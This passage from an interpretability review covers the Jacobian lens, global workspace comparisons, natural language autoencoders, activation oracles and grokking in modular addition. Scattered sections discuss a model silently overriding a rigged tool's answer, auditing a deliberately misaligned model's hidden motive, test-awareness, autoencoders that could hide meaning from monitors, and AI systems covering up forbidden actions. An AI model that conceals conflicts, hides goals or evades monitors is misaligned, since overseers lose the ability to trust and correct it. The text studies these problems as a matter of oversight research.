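The lens can name only concepts that can be written as a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a variant, the template lens, for about 12,700 words, including longer ones. For each word, they averaged the model's activations just before the word would naturally come next, then corrected for how activations usually vary. Using this method to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

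A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the lens can't show that the eight legs belong to the spider. Lookbacks retrieve this kind of binding information. Natural language autoencoders can express such relations in sentences, though with a greater risk of inventing details.

Another objection is that the Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes, averaged over many prompts, while a swap makes a large change inside the model as it processes one prompt. The model may respond to the large change in ways the linear approximation misses. The swap results don't depend on the approximation being exact, because the researchers ran the real model after each change. But a failed swap is hard to interpret. When the number swaps failed, the model may have been calculating outside the J-space, or the lens may have found the wrong directions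 for numbers.

Nanda sees an advantage in tiny changes because a large change sets off further computation and brings in associated ideas, while a tiny one mostly reveals what is already there. Nanda still expects the lens to miss some concepts and misrepresent others, and thinks these errors matter more when researchers intervene than when they only read the lens.

Nanda also replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. The replication makes it unlikely that the main findings are specific to Claude. On some of the Qwen prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. "France" and "Paris" might therefore share a general "French" direction, with no separate step between them. Nanda thinks this probably doesn't explain the Claude results, but remains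 unconvinced of some of the finer claims about the J-space's structure.

### Comparison with the brain's workspace

In global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which makes it available to all these systems. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded to the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They find the parallels striking but identify several differences.

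Ignition is the sudden, all-or-nothing change in brain activity when something enters awareness. Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft didn't show ignition. Anthropic then added the experiment with mixed countries, in which later layers settle on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-nothing change, though in their commentary they still describe ignition as not fully demonstrated.

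They also thought that 25 active concepts was too many, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. Further tests suggested that many of the 25 were redundant. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly the whole category appeared within a few words, including animals the model hadn't read yet. The model seems to hold a few ideas at a time, each spread over many words.

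A more basic difference is that transformers lack recurrence. Signals in the brain's workspace keep circulating, whereas a transformer processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that having many layers may partly substitute for processing over time, since each layer can build on the one before, and that a model can also carry its reasoning forward by writing tokens and reading them back. A model can also look up its states at earlier tokens, so it depends less than a brain does on keeping information active.

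In the *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, question whether the J-space is a single system. They accept that some representations are available for both report and reasoning, but these might become available through several unrelated mechanisms. The representations' wide influence could also be partly a result of the method, because the lens selects directions that affect many outputs. The heads that copy J-space content are some evidence of a shared mechanism, but nobody has yet explained what determines which content enters the J-space. The paper also doesn't show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised systems, as the theory supposes for the brain.

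### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness in 1995. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it freely for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a certain state. Gurnee and colleagues study only the functions associated with access consciousness and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

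In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed J-space content from layers 38 to 54. The models still wrote coherently, but they used far less of the language of experience and described themselves more mechanically. Their descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way. The J-space therefore helps the models write about experience in general, so this result is not evidence that they have experiences themselves.

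The implications of these findings for experience depend on a dispute that the experiments can't settle. Dehaene and Naccache expect the supposed problem of subjective experience to disappear once scientists understand access in enough detail, so for them a working global workspace counts directly towards consciousness. Butlin and colleagues think the results make it modestly more likely that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain. Experience might require a living body or some other condition that human brains meet and language models don't. Anthropic says it is unclear whether any experiment could show that Claude does or doesn't have experiences.

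## Translating internal states into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an internal state in a short passage of English, whereas the Jacobian lens gives only a list of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The descriptions are easy to read but often contain invented details, and researchers disagree on how much the descriptions reveal about a model's reasoning.

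### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes four or five short snippets describing it. The reconstructor receives only this text and computes an estimate of the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the estimate, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

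Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the constant guess scores 0.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt the verbalizer to describe a vector, and they insert a rescaled h where a word's embedding would normally go. An unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore started by cutting texts off at random points and asking Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to write this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor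 to produce the activation from the list. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then continues without the summaries. In the version for open models, each step works like this:

1. The target model processes ordinary text, and the researchers save some of its activations.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector.
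4. An update makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more probable, and ordinary regression improves the reconstructor.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the FVE rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

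### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revisited the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the newline before the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme.

To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

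Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

They made this change only at the newline. In one sample, the model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Once α reached 0.5, making the added vector half as long as the activation, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers count the steering as successful about half the time. Some of the other lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

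The change affected the end of the line, whereas Jacopin's changes at the newline in small open models had mostly affected the next word. But the reconstructed vector is not a good substitute for the real one. The rhyme stayed the same when the researchers replaced the activation in Opus 4.6 with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement did consistently produce "mouse". The NLA used there was trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

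Because the edited text contains the word "mouse", the added vector might just promote that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with a second experiment. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model then chose odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, even though the edit didn't name a number.

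They take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the state could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition to give a certain answer, because the same steering would affect any of these. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

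### Why an English prompt got a Russian reply

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

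They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated on what the user's native language "really" was.

This suggested that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for slight signs of a foreign speaker and reply in that speaker's language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the explanation because the search didn't depend on the NLA, though retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test.

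### Why a false description can score well

The loss doesn't require words to have their usual meanings. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "Russian" and "Korean" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before computing its estimate. The reconstructed vectors and the loss would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would look for the wrong training data. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that this holds for any consistent relabelling and any score based on reconstruction. The summaries and the penalty keep the descriptions in ordinary English. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

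The finished NLAs show little sign of such a private code. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï also tested the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations with a reconstructor from a different NLA, and it distinguished true accounts from false ones at least as well as the NLA's own reconstructor. With Gemma 3 12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better on some tests.

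A description of an internal state can be in plain English and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a hypothetical description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to locate the activation. The second, which a safety researcher would care about more, earns credit only if it moves the estimate closer to the activation, h. A false claim about the state's purpose would earn just as much credit if it moved the estimate equally close.

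The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation indicates that the text is a history of Korea, the verbalizer can add a king who would fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace a statement in a description to any particular part of the activation.

In an experiment by Zhang and Turner, reconstruction selected only weakly for sensible content. Denamganaï reports that they trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, starting one on deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, the NLA started on implausible descriptions had an FVE of 0.68, and the standard one had 0.70. But a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the standard NLA's figure from 21%. A model's judgement of plausibility isn't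 a measure of truth, but the experiment shows that very different descriptions can reconstruct activations almost equally well.

### Which claims to believe

Researchers call these invented details confabulations. For example, the description at the couplet's newline quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus was processing.

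The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Most of these claims were still related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens, but repetition isn't independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and could lead the verbalizer to the same mistake.

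The reconstructor is a weak check on whether claims are true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results were noisy. Deleting a false claim also increased the error more if the claim was related to the text, as we would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the text rather than truth. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audited 1,517 claims from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on a false claim's wording.

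All of these checks concern the text the model was reading. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to verify, so researchers test them with other methods. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy at that point rather than planned to deceive the user.

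Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to remove the errors through training. They built NLAs for Qwen3-8B, and for the last 50 of 550 training steps they added a reward for claims that a judge model could confirm. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Applying the reward throughout training mostly made them vaguer. For an announcement about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA named two wrong universities, while the NLA rewarded throughout training wrote "likely university setting". The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state, which it could not check, so the reward did not directly train the claims that matter most for interpretability.

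### Asking a question about an activation

Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, gives a target model an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and saves activations from the conversation that follows. It then trains a second model to answer questions about those activations, using the instruction to determine the correct answers.

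*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this approach. An oracle's prompt can contain one or more activations, followed by any question in ordinary language. The oracle is trained to answer yes-or-no questions and questions about hidden instructions, and to predict the tokens before or after an activation. It is then tested on information that isn't in the text, such as a secret trained into the target model.

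Training an oracle on labelled questions directly rewards correct answers, while training it on reconstruction doesn't. But researchers can only label what they already know, so the oracle has to generalise from simple facts about instructions and texts to questions about a model's reasoning. Someone also has to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone looking at the Russian reply would have asked whether the model suspected a hidden native language. If someone had asked, the oracle could have based a plausible guess on the question itself.

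Rewording a question could shift the scores of oracles trained for Opus 4.6 by 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could hardly predict which of two answers a model was about to give, scoring 0.55 on a measure where chance is 0.5. The oracle also made up answers to arithmetic problems.

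A correct answer can also mislead, since the oracle may have recovered the prompt from the activations and worked out the answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that earlier benchmarks could be passed without any access to a model's internals. Given the activations from every token, a trained model could reproduce the original text almost word for word. From a single activation, it usually recovered something similar in meaning and structure but got details wrong.

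The same objection applies to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), whose descriptions might only restate the text the model read. Researchers can test this with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbalizer to several such models while they read identical text. The descriptions differed with the model's weights, so the verbalizer can't have been only restating the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, but other methods of comparing models were better at detecting broader misalignment.

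### What a reader can learn from the descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's activations can convey things the model fails to report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by language learners, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the learner's native language. For almost all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the document itself.

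They also found that results on all of their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer. The verbalizer may replace details that matter to an auditor with text that improves reconstruction more.

Denamganaï tested whether a reader can use a description to tell a true account from a false one. A language model wrote a short, true account of each of 96 conversations, then altered one or two of its claims to make up to eight false versions. A judge model read the NLA's description and chose the account it supported. The score is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one, with ties counted as half. Some accounts are easy to guess, so Denamganaï also measured a floor by giving the judge a description from the wrong conversation:

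gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12%.

| What the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 99.7% |
| NLA description, Gemma 3 12B | 26% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma 3 12B | 19% |
| NLA description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Logit lens | at most 7% |

When the false accounts described other conversations instead, the judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions. The descriptions evidently contain enough to recognise a conversation, but little of the detail that separates a true account from a slightly altered one. The result for the conversation itself was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï had discarded false accounts that a judge with the transcript failed to reject. Some of the missing detail may also be hard to get from a single activation by any method, since a general linear probe on Qwen's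 activations gained only 17%.

For interpretability, it matters more whether descriptions reveal causes that aren't visible in the text. Both studies tested this by putting a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question and running the model again without it, to see whether the hint had caused the wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on this test stopped improving early in training and that none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï's results suggest that activations do contain such information, at least in the two models studied. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

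NLAs are also impractical for describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because they write about 500 tokens for each activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations and describing the result. Averaging helped reveal that a model was making up information, since the signal was present throughout the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they were readable mainly at one position.

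### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic uses NLAs to audit models before release. In a test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. NLA output also suggested that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a common coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

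On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had moved away from seeking complete explanations of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier.

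Researchers have turned to translating activations into text partly because a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach, and translation is more manageable. Another reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points to incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and a partial answer may be enough to find the cause.

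Some of Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models are now based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

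## How a small network learned clock arithmetic

Methods for reading a trained model's states don't explain how training produced those states. Researchers have come closest to explaining this for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A small transformer trained only on examples of such sums can learn to solve them using trigonometry.

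Researchers became interested in the task after one of them forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect this had revealed. They trained small transformers on part of a table of results and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't use its digits. In one run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the unseen half until step 100,000 and was nearly perfect there only at close to a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking, after a word for deep understanding in Robert Heinlein's fiction.

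### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Their main model was a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it mastered the rest after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, or epochs. They found that it adds a and b in three steps:

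1. The embedding turns each number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

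The wrapping around needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their coordinates are (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give

cos = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

The point (0.62, 0.78) is at 51.4°, the position of the number 1. The third step then scores every candidate, and the network adds up the scores from different frequencies:

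| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every frequency gives the right answer a score of 1, but different frequencies give their next-highest scores to different answers, so the right answer has a clearly higher total than the rest. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

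### Weights, activations and ablations

The first evidence of this method came from the network's weights. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had significant strength, and the later layers used five of those. The weights from the MLP layer to the output depended almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

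Along those ten directions, the MLP layer's activations also followed the predicted cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

In the ablations, removing any of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the other components were evidently slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give. This is strong evidence that the network relies on these frequencies, though researchers still dispute how it combines them.

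### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues then measured two losses over the course of training: the loss when they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, and the training loss when they removed those frequencies. They found that training had three phases.

Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised answers. Its training loss fell even with the five frequencies removed, so it was not yet using the angles. The angle circuit formed from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the training loss without the five frequencies rose, so the network was increasingly relying on angles for sums it already answered correctly. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network removed the memorised answers. Its weights shrank sharply, and the test loss collapsed only then. Before that, the memorised answers had presumably interfered with the circuit's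 answers to unseen sums.

The sudden success therefore came at the end of a gradual change, much as induction heads form after a long build-up. But the two measurements require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### Why the training data don't decide

A lookup table of the roughly 3,800 training sums fits those sums as well as the angle method does. The two differ only on the 8,900 or so sums the network never sees in training, so something in the training setup other than the loss on the training data must determine which one the network learns.

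In these experiments it was mostly weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. One form of it adds a penalty to the loss:

total = loss on the data + (λ/2) × sum of squared weights

The network now benefits from fitting the data with smaller weights. A lookup table grows with the number of training sums, while the angle method stays the same size. Nanda and colleagues found that the finished angle circuit needed less weight than memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes grokking as a memorising circuit competing with a generalising one, though the idea that no other kind of circuit matters in modular addition is only a hypothesis.

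Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that much depends on λ. They trained two-layer networks on 80% of all sums and gave a tenth of the training examples random answers.

| Weight decay λ | Correct training examples | Random training examples | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | nearly all learned | nearly all memorised | nearly 100% correct |
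| 0.0005 | learned | ignored | mostly correct |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

At 0.0001, the network had learned the rule and memorised the exceptions as well, so the two procedures can exist side by side.

Researchers disagree about whether grokking needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that took a million steps. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also proves that delayed generalisation can occur without it in a simpler model. Other features of training can evidently favour the general solution. Power and colleagues found, for example, that some random noise in the updates helped.

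The size of the starting weights also affects grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss formed an L shape, low for all large weights, while test loss formed a U, low only in the middle. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data straight away, then drift slowly towards the size at which it also generalises. The researchers used this relationship to produce grokking with images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic.

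With enough data there is no delay, because training and test loss fall together. With less data, the delay grows quickly. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations using 25 to 30% of the table, and found that each percentage point of data they removed increased the median time to grok by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes grokking take five to eight times as long.

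### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock. They trained a transformer with constant attention, which always combines the two numbers in equal parts. This model also placed the numbers on circles, but averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

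This works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on, as if identifying a slice of pizza. The clock has to multiply sines and cosines, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons. The score of a candidate answer is roughly

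|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so some sums get a much weaker signal than others. These four pairs all add up to 1 modulo 7, with k = 1:

| Sum | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.22 |

The points for 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. A network can compensate by using circles with other frequencies. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embeddings, and 91.4% when they kept three. With one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's outputs and the clock formula about 75%.

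They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and saw a fairly sharp switch from the pizza method to the clock method. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are two different algorithms. They studied hundreds of networks, analysing all the neurons that shared a frequency as a group. In the first layer, supposed clocks and pizzas had the same disc-shaped representation, even in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples. They conclude that the clock as described is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. According to them, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already found one general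 divide-and-conquer method behind both kinds of network.

Even so, the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. In their standard transformer, the correct answer's score depended much less on a − b than it did in their constant-attention transformer. The dispute is therefore partly about how similar two computations must be to count as one algorithm. Testing the networks' answers can't settle it, because both kinds of network can get every sum right.

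*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime also add on a circle, after relabelling the numbers by their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. To multiply 4 by 3, a network can add the exponents 2 and 3, which makes 5, or 1 modulo 4. The answer is therefore 2¹ = 2, which matches 4 × 3 = 12, or 2 modulo 5. With the Fourier transform suited to multiplication, the embeddings use few frequencies. A different mathematical description had made them seem to use many, which suggested a less orderly method.

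### Deriving the solution from gradient descent

Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that a trained network uses. Several studies from 2026 instead try to derive that procedure, or the time it takes to appear, from the training rule.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explained why each neuron settles on one frequency. They analysed a network with two layers, no attention and neurons that square their input. A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its strength in the input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the mismatch in phase, meaning how far the input and output waves are from lining up correctly. While the weights are small, gradient descent gives approximately

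α′ = 2pαβ cos D

β′ = pα² cos D

D′ = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

where ′ marks a rate of change and p is the modulus. As the waves line up, cos D approaches 1 and the frequency grows faster. None of the equations for one frequency involves another, so the frequencies grow independently and the one with the best start wins.

A frequency needs only a small initial advantage to far outgrow another. If D is already 0 and α² = 2β², the equations reduce to β′ = 2pβ², so a frequency that starts 10% stronger than another grows a hundredfold in the time the other grows tenfold.

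They also proved that if the neurons cover all frequencies and phases evenly, the network's outputs peak highest at the right answer. False peaks half as high appear at 2a and 2b, which are 6 and 3 for 3 + 5 modulo 7. With large enough weights, softmax gives these false peaks almost no probability.

The theory covers training on every possible sum, starting from very small weights. This leaves no unseen sums, so there is no delay between memorisation and generalisation to explain. To study grokking, He and colleagues relied on experiments. They again saw memorisation followed by generalisation, and found that weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron.

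Their analysis also describes the weights as waves from the start, which they knew to do from the earlier reverse-engineering. Wang and colleagues instead derived the waves from the training data. When the first number is 2, the answer for any second number y is y + 2, so this part of the data amounts to a shift by two places. Every other first number gives a different shift, and shifts can be applied in any order with the same result. Such operations share a set of basic patterns, and each operation only multiplies each pattern by a constant. For shifts around a circle, those patterns are the Fourier waves.

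In Wang and colleagues' equations, a frequency survives only if it initially grows faster than weight decay shrinks it. This matches their experiments, where most neurons shrank towards zero and the few that grew each concentrated on one frequency. The derivation assumes small weights and is exact only for complete, correct data, though they estimated the error that missing sums and random answers introduce. They also used the derivation to predict which frequencies a network would learn for another operation, XOR, and found those frequencies in experiments. That comes closer to predicting a procedure than any result on addition, because researchers already knew the solution for addition.

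Other work derives the length of the delay. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, predict that it is proportional to

1 / (η × λ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, so halving either one doubles the wait. In their account, weight decay prevents the network from fitting its training data exactly. In a two-layer network, the share of each component of the target that remains as error is

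2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how easily the network can change its output in that direction. If λ is 0.01, a component with Λ = 1 keeps an error of 2%, while one with Λ = 0.02 keeps 50%. These errors are too small to make the training answers wrong, but they go on strengthening the frequencies that the network still represents poorly. Eventually those frequencies are strong enough to get unseen sums right. The predicted timing held across a grid of 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and in a smaller grid of transformers that didn't meet the theory's assumptions.

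Pracher and colleagues proved the formula for the remaining error assuming that Λ stays fixed. To describe how Λ grows, they followed a single frequency and assumed that it barely mixes with others and that the error strengthens it. They also replaced the jump in test accuracy with a threshold that the theory doesn't calculate.

Like the formula for when induction heads emerge, the timing law can't identify the procedure. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the same dependence exactly for linear models, which don't learn new features. Pracher and colleagues accept that timing alone isn't evidence of feature learning.

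None of these proofs covers the full training of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which used learned attention, ordinary starting weights and 30% of the sums. No one has proved that such a network must move from memorised answers to angles, either. The theories that explain the frequencies work best with small starting weights, but large starting weights tend to make the delay longer.

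### Whether language models add this way

Language models learn base-ten arithmetic from ordinary text, and their sums don't wrap around. A lookup table for every sum of two numbers below 100 would need only 10,000 entries, so correct answers to such sums are weak evidence of which method a model uses.

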